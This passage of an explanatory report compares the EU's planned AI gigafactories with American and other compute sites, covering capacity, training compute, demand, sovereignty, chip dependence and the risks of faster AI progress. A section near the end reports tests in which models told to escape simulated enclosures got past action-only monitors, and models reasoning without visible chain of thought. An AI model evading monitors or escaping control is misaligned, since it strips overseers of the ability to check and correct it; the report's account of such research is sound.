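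|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1, Tennessee | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle, Indiana | 300,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle, Indiana | 690,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,475,000 |
| October 2027 (projected) | Google's Goodnight, Texas | 2.0 million |
| November 2027 (projected) | QTS Cedar Rapids, Iowa | 3.5 million |
| January 2028 (projected) | Meta's Hyperion, Louisiana | 3.7 million |

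A large gigafactory must eventually have at least 100,000 H100-equivalents, which Colossus 1 had in September 2024. If the gigafactory reaches that minimum in 2029, it will be more than four years behind Colossus 1. In March 2026, four months before EuroHPC JU opened the tender, New Carlisle passed the 600,000 H100-equivalents required of all seven gigafactories combined.

If the record kept doubling every seven months, it would grow about sixfold in the 18 months that consortia have to open Phase 1. That rate is uncertain because it comes from a line fitted to only ten record-setting points. When Epoch AI varied the data at random within their likely errors, the estimated annual growth ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold, or a doubling every five to ten months.

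Epoch AI also expected growth to be uneven, with no site much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027 and then several very large ones opening close together. The trend would give a little over 5 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, but Epoch AI's projection for that date is lower.

Even these projected dates are probably optimistic. In June, Epoch AI expected Prometheus to reach 1.0 million H100-equivalents by October 2026 and QTS Cedar Rapids to open in mid-November with about 990,000. In the late November ranking, Prometheus had 770,000 and Cedar Rapids was not in the top five.

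A delay of several months at Hyperion would make little difference to the comparison with Europe. Hyperion could be eight months late and still open by September 2028, the deadline for any gigafactory whose contract dates from March 2027. It would then have about 17 times the Phase 1 minimum capacity for all seven gigafactories.

The comparison for power is similar. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028, 2.4 times the EU's 930. It projects that four other American sites will each exceed 1,500 megawatts by the end of that year.

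A site that opens in 2028 should have the advantage of getting much more computing power from each megawatt than Abilene does. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for electrical power at a single site has doubled every ten months, more slowly than the record for computing power. The two rates suggest that computing power per megawatt at the largest sites has been rising by about 40% a year.

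European consortia should be able to buy the newest chips. CDE Almería's *EU launches AI gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* reports that the European Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure access to hardware. These chips would help the gigafactories catch up with the American sites of 2026, but American sites that open in 2028 will use the same chips.

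### How large a training run could each site support?

The size of a training run depends on the number of chips, their speed and how long they work:

Training computation (FLOP) = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Suppose a run lasts 90 days (about 7.78 million seconds) at 40% utilisation and uses 16-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 can do 989 trillion operations a second. For 100,000 H100s:

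100,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.78 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

For Abilene, with the equivalent of 1,019,000 H100s:

1,019,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.78 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

Training Grok 4, a 2025 model, took about 5 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations. On the same assumptions, 100,000 H100s would need almost five months to do that much computation, and Abilene would need about two weeks. Compute thresholds in AI laws use the same unit.

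Eight-bit arithmetic, which Epoch AI thinks most frontier runs use, would double both results, and a utilisation of 30% would lower both by a quarter. The choice of unit, however, affects only the European result. A gigafactory could reach 100,000 on EuroHPC JU's scale with about 29,000 GB200s, which by Nvidia's specifications would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the same 90 days.

The least realistic assumption is that every chip works on one run for three months. A site can have several users at once, as Colossus 2 does with Anthropic, the AI coding company Cursor and SpaceXAI itself. The result for Abilene is therefore an upper limit on what OpenAI could do there if it ran nothing else.

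A developer could also exceed the computing limit of a single site by linking several campuses for one training run. Epoch AI describes this as uncommon, though developers have done it for runs smaller than the largest ones. The seven gigafactories could in principle do the same, and their combined 600,000 H100-equivalents would provide about 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. But seven separate consortia would have to suspend their other customers' work at the same time and connect sites in at least seven countries. A single large gigafactory, with 100,000 H100-equivalents, is a more realistic basis for comparison. Even that figure may be too high, because a Lot 2 consortium may put 75,000 at one site and the rest elsewhere.

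### Europe's share of the world total

Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold about 20.2 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. The full EU programme's minimum capacity would be about 3% of that, and Phase 1 about 1%. These shares will be smaller by the time the sites open, because chip makers will have sold several more years' worth of faster chips.

The result is similar when measured by power. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database have a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a range of 30–79%. If it covers about the same share of IT power, the world total is around 34 gigawatts, and the EU's 930 megawatts would be just under 3% of that.

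Other countries besides the United States also have larger plans than the EU. DayOne's Nusajaya site in Malaysia had about 280,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026, more than all seven gigafactories together must have in Phase 1. OpenAI's Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates could reach 2 million in early 2028. China looks closer to Europe, at least at the one site for which Epoch AI has published a detailed comparison. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of Colossus 2's computing power, roughly as much as one completed gigafactory.

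The European public supercomputer JUPITER has about 24,000 H100-equivalents, less than a fiftieth of the AI computing power of Colossus 2. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) places it among the ten most powerful systems in the world, based on the TOP500. That ranking uses the high-precision arithmetic of scientific simulation and includes only machines whose owners submit results. A second European machine of JUPITER's class, Alice Recoque, is due in 2027.

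Companies are also building in Europe without gigafactory money. Their total capacity is hard to establish, because Epoch AI concentrates on the United States and on large sites, and many European data centres are small. The clearest example is the private Start Campus site at Sines, the port where Portugal also wants to put its gigafactory. Epoch AI estimates that the site had 32,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026 and projects 470,000 by September 2027. If that happens on time, the site will have more than twice the Phase 1 minimum of all seven gigafactories combined, a year before the first of them has to open. Nscale, the British cloud company in the Nordic-Baltic bid, owns the chips, and Microsoft uses them.

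## Who will use the EU gigafactories, and could they produce frontier models?

A completed gigafactory will have enough computing power to train large AI models, adapt existing ones and run them for many users, but probably too little to train a frontier model of 2028 or 2029. As of October 2025, only one European developer, Mistral in Paris, had trained models on a comparable scale, and Mistral is building its own data centres. EuroHPC JU lets consortia sell capacity to hyperscalers, which are mostly American. This makes the sites easier to finance but weakens the claim that they will make Europe more independent.

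### The Commission's case

The European Commission argues that Europeans who need thousands of chips have few good options at home. Kyosovska and Renda explain in *EU Plans for AI (Giga)Factories* (2025), a study for the Brussels think tank CEPS, that start-ups and research groups typically rent from foreign cloud companies or negotiate for time on national supercomputers that are poorly suited to AI work. EuroHPC JU says that companies and public administrations will move their most sensitive work to a gigafactory only if they are certain that no foreign government can reach their data and models. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, calls this "sovereign compute", according to Techzine's *EU's €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash*.

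The Commission also wants public demand to start a market, because investors hesitate to build a site without customers, who cannot plan to use a site that does not exist. Quartz (2026) reported that the Commission expects the gigafactories and the smaller AI factories together to more than double the EU's AI computing capacity.

Events in 2026 have strengthened the argument about dependence. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off non-American access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after their release, according to The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026). In January, the US House of Representatives had passed a bill that would let the Commerce Department license remote access to American computing, including rented chips. A gigafactory could not have restored access to Anthropic's models, but it could have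 given European users somewhere to run alternatives, such as models whose weights anyone can download.

### Who has enough work to fill a gigafactory?

When Ursula von der Leyen launched the idea of AI gigafactories in February 2025, she said they would develop "the most advanced very large models". Julia Hess, a researcher at the Berlin think tank interface, told Science|Business that this goal "was never very realistic".

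In *Built for Purpose?*, Hess and Sieker (2025) counted the developers that might need such a site. They used Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a level OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first to reach, in March 2023. By October 2025 there were 36 such models. American developers had trained 28, Chinese developers six and Mistral two. Five companies accounted for 25 of the 36.

The count understates China's total, because many Chinese developers do not disclose how much computation they use. If anything, it overstates Europe's position, because 10²⁵ FLOP was no longer close to the frontier by then. Grok 4 had used about 50 times as much.

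Hess and Sieker describe two ways to run a gigafactory. In the first, one or a few very large customers take most of the capacity, as OpenAI does at Abilene. They consider this unlikely in Europe because there is only one obvious candidate. In the second, the site serves many companies, start-ups and universities with smaller needs. This looks more feasible, but the site would probably not be used to train frontier models.

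A gigafactory would also face tough competition from "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, often at lower prices. Some of the leading neoclouds, such as Nebius and Nscale, are European, so a gigafactory would not be the only European supplier. Hess and Sieker therefore recommend that gigafactories compete on services such as training, software and support, and group customers by industry, for example carmakers in Germany. EuroHPC JU has taken up part of this advice by buying managed services. Open Future notes that bidders must show evidence of customers, such as letters of intent or signed contracts.

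Others worry more about supply than demand. Grzegorz Soczewka, quoted in Poland Insight's *Poland's planned AI gigafactories could strengthen Europe's digital sovereignty*, says suppliers may soon be unable to provide all the computing power users want. Techzine reports that demand for data centres in Europe has exceeded supply for five years in a row, and Deutsche Telekom has sold out its AI data centre in Munich.

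These claims are compatible with Hess and Sieker's. Europe can be short of computing power while having very few customers who need tens of thousands of chips each. Filling a large gigafactory would take 5,000 companies, each using 20 H100-equivalents around the clock. Kyosovska and Renda report that only 13.5% of European businesses used AI in 2024, and 41% of large ones. Those shares have probably risen since, but a business that uses AI usually buys access to another company's model. The company running the model rents the chips, and it is often American. The gigafactories are therefore more likely to end up working mainly for non-European companies than to stand idle.

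Kyosovska and Renda also worry about location. They compared the first 13 AI factories with data on patents, scientific papers, start-up investment and job vacancies, and found that most were far from Europe's leading AI regions. Only the sites in Sweden and Finland had energy prices comparable to those in the United States and China. The gigafactories could be built elsewhere, and a customer renting chips remotely has little reason to care where the chips are. But an operator with expensive electricity will struggle to match a neocloud's prices, and one far from an AI centre may find it harder to hire specialists. The Nordic-Baltic group has an advantage on energy, since it has chosen a site in Finland and is looking for one in Sweden.

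### Mistral and the AI factories

Mistral, Europe's most prominent AI company, is the best test of whether a successful European developer would want a gigafactory. Public computing helped it when it was small. It built Mistral 7B, one of its early models, on Leonardo, an EU supercomputer in Italy, according to S&P Global (2025).

Since then, Mistral has been arranging its own capacity. In February 2026 it announced a $1.2 billion investment in a data centre in Sweden, and in late March it raised hundreds of millions of euros for another near Paris. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, $1.2 billion would pay for about 32 megawatts, roughly a quarter of what a medium gigafactory must eventually support. Mistral and the neocloud Fluidstack also plan a larger campus in France, which would reach one gigawatt in 2028. Hess and Sieker warn that many projects of this kind have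 not progressed beyond an announcement.

Mistral could still rent part of a gigafactory, and it has reportedly discussed joining a French bid. But it did not wait for the programme, which had been delayed repeatedly, and a fast-growing developer can rarely plan its next model around a public tender. Mistral's history suggests that a gigafactory would suit a fairly narrow group of developers, those that have outgrown the free computing time at an AI factory but cannot yet finance their own site. Europe may have more of these than it has frontier developers, but nobody has published a good count.

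The AI factories provide only limited evidence, because many began offering services in 2025 or 2026. One lesson is that cheap or free computing is not enough if it is awkward to use. Synthesia, a British company that generates video with AI, builds its products on Amazon's and Google's clouds. Its representative told S&P Global that the specific software on EU supercomputers makes it harder to move commercial work on and off them.

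The application process may put off companies too. An AI factory gives free access to projects that pass a review by outside experts, and each project has a fixed duration. This works well for research but poorly for a business that has to serve customers every day. Kyosovska and Renda expected more than 65% of gigafactory capacity to be for commercial use, compared with about 10% of the total at AI factories. Heavy use of AI factories would therefore be weak evidence of how many companies will pay to use a gigafactory.

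### Hyperscalers as anchor customers

EuroHPC JU's answer to the demand problem is to let consortia sell to customers from anywhere in the world. An anchor customer may be a hyperscaler, and EuroHPC JU notes that large cloud companies can help a site open early and become commercially viable, particularly in Phase 1. Such a customer may run its share of the machines itself and sell services to its own users. Those services may then be exempt from most of the sovereignty conditions:

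| Condition | The gigafactory itself | Services run by an anchor customer |
|---|---|---|
| Data stays in the EU, under the jurisdiction of a member state | Applies | May be exempt |
| Staff of the EU coordinator or host run critical systems from inside the EU | Applies | The customer may run its own services |
| The operator screens the final users | Applies | Applies |

The exemption matters because American law can require an American company to hand over data it stores abroad. EuroHPC JU wants the core of each site to be immune to such access. A hospital renting from the consortium would have this protection, but one renting from a hyperscaler in the same building might not. EU data protection law and the AI Act would still apply in both cases.

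Several safeguards limit what a hyperscaler could do. Each consortium must have a coordinator that is under European control and leads the project in practice. EuroHPC JU's broad definition of control includes veto rights, board seats, and commercial or financial links that give decisive influence. A hyperscaler that bought most of a site's output might break this rule if its contract gave it decisive influence over the coordinator. The consortium must also get permission from the Public Governance Body, the public board that oversees each site, before signing any access agreement with a foreign entity that could raise concerns about EU security or autonomy.

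Bidders that start with a few large customers should also present a "clear, proportionate and time-bound strategy" for attracting more European customers. The wording leaves the timetable to the bidder, and the sovereignty conditions set no maximum share for hyperscalers. The strategy's effect will depend on the contract's terms and whether EuroHPC JU enforces them.

The European AI Forum, which represents more than 3,000 AI entrepreneurs, had asked for stricter rules in a March 2026 letter, *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process*. It urged EuroHPC JU to reject any consortium in which a non-European hyperscaler had a dominant position, and to reserve capacity for European users, with exceptions only where they served European interests. EuroHPC JU partly met the first request through the rule on European control. It did not adopt the second, and foreign customers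 need prior approval only if they raise concerns.

Open Future argues that the companies with enough demand to make a gigafactory viable are largely the ones whose dominance the programme is meant to reduce. It cites the impact assessment for the Cloud and AI Development Act, a proposed EU law that forms part of a plan to at least triple Europe's data centre capacity. According to the assessment, developers often lease new space to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because these contracts give them a faster return. The three companies are likely to account for about 65% of European data centre demand by 2028.

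That figure covers data centres of every kind, so it describes the market the gigafactories are entering and does not predict who will use them. But the pattern is already visible at Sines in Portugal, where Microsoft uses chips that Nscale owns at a private site. Private money for the gigafactories may also come from American investors. Open Future cites research by SOMO, a Dutch organisation that studies multinational companies, which found that American investors already finance much of Europe's data centre expansion.

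Supporters can reply that a hyperscaler's payments would keep a site in business until European demand grows. The site, its power supply and much of its expertise would stay in Europe. But an anchor customer is valuable because it signs a long contract for a lot of capacity. If European demand arrives in the third year of a ten-year contract, that capacity will already be taken.

The Future Society's *Future-Proofing EU AI Gigafactories* (2026) proposes reserving capacity for European users and letting the operator cut back foreign access when European users need more. A hyperscaler serving as the anchor customer would pay less for capacity it might lose, and banks would lend less against its contract, so there is a trade-off between securing an anchor customer and prioritising European users.

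EuroHPC JU's scoring puts more weight on finance than on sovereignty. Financial feasibility is worth 40 of the 100 points for a bid's quality, and a long contract with a rich American company would help a bidder there. Strategic autonomy and European added value are worth 12, although sovereignty also affects parts of the technical score. Strong finances cannot fully make up for weak sovereignty, because a bid with fewer than 35 of the 60 raw points for European added value fails.

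### Dependence on American chips

A gigafactory with no American customers would still depend on American technology. The Commission's letters of intent on chip supplies are with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, all of which are American (The Next Web, 2026). A senior EU official told Euronews that Europe wants to build up its own capacity but also "to do some AI right now" (*EU opens call for seven gigafactories to train next generation AI technologies*, 2026).

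Before the tender opened, 18 members of the European Parliament warned the Commission about relying on one chip supplier. Regnier did not respond directly to their concerns, according to Techzine. Adding AMD and Qualcomm would reduce Europe's dependence on Nvidia, but Europe would still depend on US government decisions. All 11 accelerators for which EuroHPC JU publishes performance scores come from the US companies Nvidia, AMD or Google.

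Software deepens the dependence because developers program Nvidia chips with CUDA, a set of tools that Nvidia owns, and moving a large program to another maker's chips takes work. AMD's equivalent is open source, and some AI factories, including LUMI in Finland, already use AMD chips. EuroHPC JU expects each gigafactory to be running European-controlled cloud and AI software within four years of opening, which could mean 2032. This would make it easier to leave an American cloud platform, but the Nvidia chips would still need Nvidia's low-level software.

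*Open standards for Europe's AI Gigafactories*, an open letter from March 2026, asked the Commission to judge bidders on how heavily they rely on a single foreign supplier. EuroHPC JU gives points for avoiding dependence on one vendor, but only as part of a supply chain security category that also covers delivery, price risks and compliance with export controls. The whole category is worth 3.2 of the 100 quality points.

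The United States has shown how it could restrict chip supply. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration adopted limits on chip exports to 17 EU member states, according to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). The limits covered Portugal, Poland, Estonia and Latvia, but not Germany, Spain, Finland or Sweden. They would therefore have applied to some of the countries in the planned Nordic-Baltic gigafactory but not others. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, which leaves the US government free to decide access country by country.

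Chips already running would probably keep working under a new restriction, although repairs and software updates could become harder to get. The greater risk is to the Phase 2 expansion. If the seven sites open with their minimum of 220,000 H100-equivalents, they will still need another 380,000, nearly two thirds of the total. Stockpiling these would mean spending money on chips that would be outdated by the time they were needed.

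The US might gain leverage over the EU just by threatening to restrict chip exports. The Future Society notes that the US government threatened tariffs when the Commission acted against American technology companies under EU digital laws. Europe would be easier to pressure while it waited for several hundred thousand chips. But chip makers want European sales and would lobby against a ban, so partial limits or delays seem more likely than a complete cut-off.

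European chips are a distant alternative. EuroHPC JU encourages bidders to consider them for Phase 2 but lets each bidder decide whether they are good enough. France wants the gigafactories to test and scale up European technology instead of mainly increasing demand for Nvidia's, according to Digital Watch's *France pushes EU AI gigafactories to support European technology*. The Commission has also proposed a revised Chips Act to raise demand for European chips (Bertuzzi, *EU seeks to boost Europe's chip demand in tech sovereignty bid*, 2026). Even if these efforts succeed, a consortium that chose an unproven chip for 2028 would take a large commercial risk.

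### What the planned size can do

Whether a gigafactory can train a frontier model depends on how far the frontier has moved by the time it opens. A large site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in Hess and Sieker's count, in about three days, but matching Grok 4's training compute would take almost five months.

If earlier trends hold, however, the largest training run of late 2027 could use 25 times as many H100-equivalents as a large gigafactory is required to have. The Future Society estimates that the biggest foreign data centres could be about 50 times as large as a gigafactory when the first gigafactories open, and 200 times by 2030. Better methods may let developers train good models with less computation, but companies with larger sites can use those methods too.

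The public buyers will have much less computing power than the whole site. Suppose the EU and the host state together spend €400 million over five years on Phase 1 of a large site, at an illustrative price of €2 per H100-equivalent hour.

€400 million ÷ 5 years ÷ €2 = 40 million H100-hours a year

About 60% of that time is for development platforms. At the 40% utilisation used earlier for training runs:

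40 million × 0.6 × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year

The public share at one site could thus train one model a year with about three times the computation in Hess and Sieker's threshold, but only 7% of that used to train Grok 4. Full funding for Phase 2 would raise the available computation roughly fivefold. Such a model could be useful, especially if it were open and covered European languages well, but training it would leave other researchers no development time at that site. EuroHPC JU only requires the operator to do its best to provide a single large block of machines for such a run, so paying customers could delay it.

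The gigafactories are better suited to adapting existing models. Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on specialised data, usually needs only moderate computing power. Reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding good results, can need as much computing power as the original training. But Hess and Sieker note that developers can probably spread reinforcement learning over several sites, so it suits a network of seven gigafactories better than one enormous training run. If American and Chinese developers stop releasing the weights of strong models, Europeans will have to adapt weaker ones.

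Gigafactories could also run models for large numbers of users. Kyosovska and Renda argue that this work, called inference, needs smaller data centres closer to users. That is true for a factory robot or a vehicle that must react in milliseconds, but distance hardly matters for a chatbot or a tool that summarises documents. Running open models for hospitals, ministries and banks that do not want to use an American cloud is probably the strongest case for a gigafactory. This work does not require a European frontier developer or one very large site, so smaller data centres could compete for it.

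### Build bigger or specialise?

The Future Society still wants the sites to be ready for frontier work. It recommends designing each one so that it could grow quickly to between 500,000 and 2 million H100-equivalents, and getting chip makers to commit in writing to quantities and delivery dates. It also recommends connecting the sites with fast fibre so they could share a training run. But it accepts that large customers may never come, and wants operators to be able to switch between training, fine-tuning and inference.

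Reserving land and planning for more power would cost far less than buying the chips, so it could be a sensible precaution. But filling the space with 2 million H100-equivalents would cost around $31 billion in computing equipment at the price implied by Abilene, about $15,500 each. That is close to the sum that politicians quote for all seven sites. EuroHPC JU's scoring does not encourage this either, because it gives no extra points for size beyond 200,000 H100-equivalents for a large gigafactory or 100,000 for a medium one.

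Kyosovska and Renda would rather see Europe specialise than copy the American approach on a smaller scale. They suggest tailoring AI to particular industries, reserving part of each gigafactory for open models, and funding research into trustworthy AI and more efficient computing, such as neuromorphic chips. These chips imitate some features of the brain and could use much less energy. The Oxford Internet Institute makes a related argument against "spending resources to catch up on yesterday's frontier".

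Both point to DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that built a strong model with limited access to chips. But Hess and Sieker attribute China's progress under these limits partly to its researchers. In 2022, 47% of the world's top AI researchers came from China and 28% worked there, while Britain, France and Germany together employed 16%. A chip shortage will not produce the same inventiveness without researchers of that calibre. Europe is not clearly ahead in neuromorphic computing either. By Kyosovska and Renda's own figures, a Chinese system unveiled in August 2025 has about 2 billion artificial neurons, more than ten times as many as its European rival.

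Specialising in industrial uses carries less risk, because consortia can begin with existing models and data from European manufacturers, hospitals and public services. It would also give them a reason to recruit European customers from the start. But it may not require the minimum of 75,000 H100-equivalents at one site, and a consortium that reaches that minimum will need other customers as well.

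Some supporters of building bigger instead want to bargain for access to American models. If American companies needed computing power in Europe, governments there could ask for guaranteed access in return. The Future Society describes it as an open question whether the companies and their governments would accept such a deal. The most ambitious proposals would put 15% of the world's AI computing capacity in Europe, which is more than 50 gigawatts by their estimate. The seven gigafactories must together support at least 0.93 gigawatts, and that minimum is less than 2% of the proposed capacity.

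## Does building faster make AI more dangerous?

Building faster probably brings more capable AI sooner, which is dangerous if developers cannot yet control what they build. The concern is that more computing power lets developers train larger models, run more experiments and use more AI agents, which speeds up progress, and that methods for controlling AI do not keep up. There is good evidence that more computing power makes AI more capable, although nobody can say how much one more data centre adds. There is weaker evidence that control methods fall behind.

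### How much progress comes from computing power?

Epoch AI describes computing power as essential both for large training runs and for the experiments that lead to further progress. A company that is short of chips can test fewer ideas.

A trained model gets better if the developer uses more computation or uses it more efficiently. The computation in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. For efficiency, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a public training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models on different combinations and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The improvement in data was worth 12 times as much computation, and the improvement in model design 3.7 times as much:

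12.0 × 3.7 ≈ 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year

If these rates held for frontier models, computation would double about 2.3 times a year and efficiency would double about 0.9 times a year, so computation would account for roughly 70% of the combined growth.

That share is probably too high. The largest models in the test used 10¹⁹ FLOP, one 50-millionth of what Grok 4 used, and some methods only work well in large runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that is 1.1 times as efficient as the old one at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. The test also left out reinforcement learning and the companies' secret methods. But if some methods need large runs, more computing power also makes better algorithms more valuable, so the contributions of computing power and algorithms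 cannot be fully separated.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, credited more computing power and organisational investment for its model Gemini 4 Argon scoring above the company's usual trend, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). However, this is a developer's explanation for only one model, and a company can give a project more computing power by moving chips from another project, without building new data centres.

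### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the model's uncertainty, expressed as a number of equally likely options, used to shrink by about 2% a year and now shrinks by about 14%.

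The loss began to fall faster shortly after the first two buildings at Abilene opened, in September and December 2025. The new data centres could have caused this, but so could better data or better methods. A chart of loss against release date cannot settle the question, because it does not show where OpenAI trained each model or how many chips it used.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the online forum LessWrong, suggests a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of research at once and use computing power that had built up in the meantime. If this is right, the chips mattered, but only once researchers knew how to use them. gw presents it as the explanation to beat and does not claim that it is definitely true.

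The data fit the first part of that story. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that its sample of unseen text is small.

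Loss also misses a large part of what makes a model capable. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss has also departed from its trend while two broader measures of capability, including Epoch AI's index, have stayed on theirs. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

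Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The speed-up began roughly when models that reason at length before answering arrived. In the same few months, developers used more reinforcement learning and spent more computation on each answer, and Epoch AI cannot cleanly separate the effects of these changes. Progress did not speed up on one test that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools. So part of the faster progress may depend on having enough chips to let a model think for longer and try again.

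### Why running models matters as much as training them

An AI agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, for example by writing a program, running it and fixing the errors. Once agents do AI research, the chips that run today's models also help build the next ones.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. This pace cannot last long, because it would mean a 4,000-fold increase in a year. The researchers' use of agents could also rise much faster than the speed of their research.

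A large site could run many agents at once. If each agent needed one H100-equivalent on average, an assumption used here only for illustration, Abilene could run about a million of them day and night, far more than any AI developer has employees.

In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of raw computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, largely because newer chips are better at it. Counting H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's usual method thus understates a new site's advantage over an old one in running agents. The estimate is based on chip sales and an index of chip performance, so it measures how many agents the world could run, not how many are running or what they are doing.

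Adding AI agents may not speed up research in proportion to their number, because they need chips to test their ideas. The agents, their experiments and the main training run all compete for the same chips. If experiments are the bottleneck, new data centres become more valuable as research is automated.

Davidson describes the opposite possibility, a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software so effectively that each improvement speeds up the next, without any more chips. Halting construction would then do little, because the existing sites would be enough. Some methods help only in larger runs, which makes this less likely, but Davidson thinks the effect is small. He guesses that companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months. Their computing power hardly grows in that time, so most of the progress they measure would have to come from the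 software itself. He wants companies to publish the data that would test this.

It is unclear whether agents are already speeding up AI progress. In its October account, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, although AI was writing most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in late November, Google DeepMind leader Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building newer AI a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). That help may have grown quickly in the autumn, or the company may have had a stricter test for a "significant" speed-up.

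Large-scale reinforcement learning could explain Anthropic's recent acceleration, which many people attribute to coding agents. nostalgebraist (2024) notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread the pseudonymous writer has continued since then, that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when agents were still poor, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Reinforcement learning could have caused both changes if Anthropic adopted it at large scale later than OpenAI. This would weaken the case that AI is already accelerating its own development, but the link to data centres would remain, because reinforcement learning at that scale also needs a lot of chips.

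### Are safety methods keeping up?

Faster progress would be much less worrying if developers could reliably check what their models intend and stop them when necessary. One of their main ways to check is to read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

This method is getting weaker. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. When the institute told recent models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, they more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. Because these models were following instructions, the test measures their capability and gives little evidence of whether they would choose to escape.

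Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that a model's ability to reason without writing its reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining. This is the clearest connection between computing power and weaker oversight. If more chips improve pretraining, they also tend to make a model's written reasoning less useful for supervising it, which weakens oversight unless developers find a replacement.

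There is no agreed way to compare the speed of safety research with the speed of AI progress, so saying that safety research is "falling behind" is partly a judgement. But people who run frontier laboratories seem to share it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the loss data to support a proposal for common limits. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the proposal, under which each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also wants to work on shared measures. He writes that, given the uncertainties about alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend), "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

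Anthropic and OpenAI are both still expanding. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's is growing about threefold a year.

### The proposed federal moratorium

On 25 March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat from New York, announced a bill to halt construction of AI data centres across the United States.

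Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez mainly argue that slowing AI down would "give democracy a chance to catch up", according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Sanders says Congress is far behind in understanding AI, while a few very rich people make decisions that will reshape the economy, democracy and "the future of humanity". They argue that a slowdown would also stop a race between countries to build an AI that "destroys the planet". Ocasio-Cortez stresses harms that have already happened, such as surveillance, sexual deepfakes and higher electricity bills.

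The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would ban new sites, stop work on unfinished ones and prevent owners from upgrading existing ones. The ban on upgrades would probably rule out replacing old chips with faster ones, but machines already running could continue. The Act would cover any data centre used to develop or run AI models "at scale", as well as sites above 20 megawatts with liquid cooling or with racks that can draw at least 20 kilowatts.

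The halt would last until Congress passed laws that met several conditions and expressly ended it:

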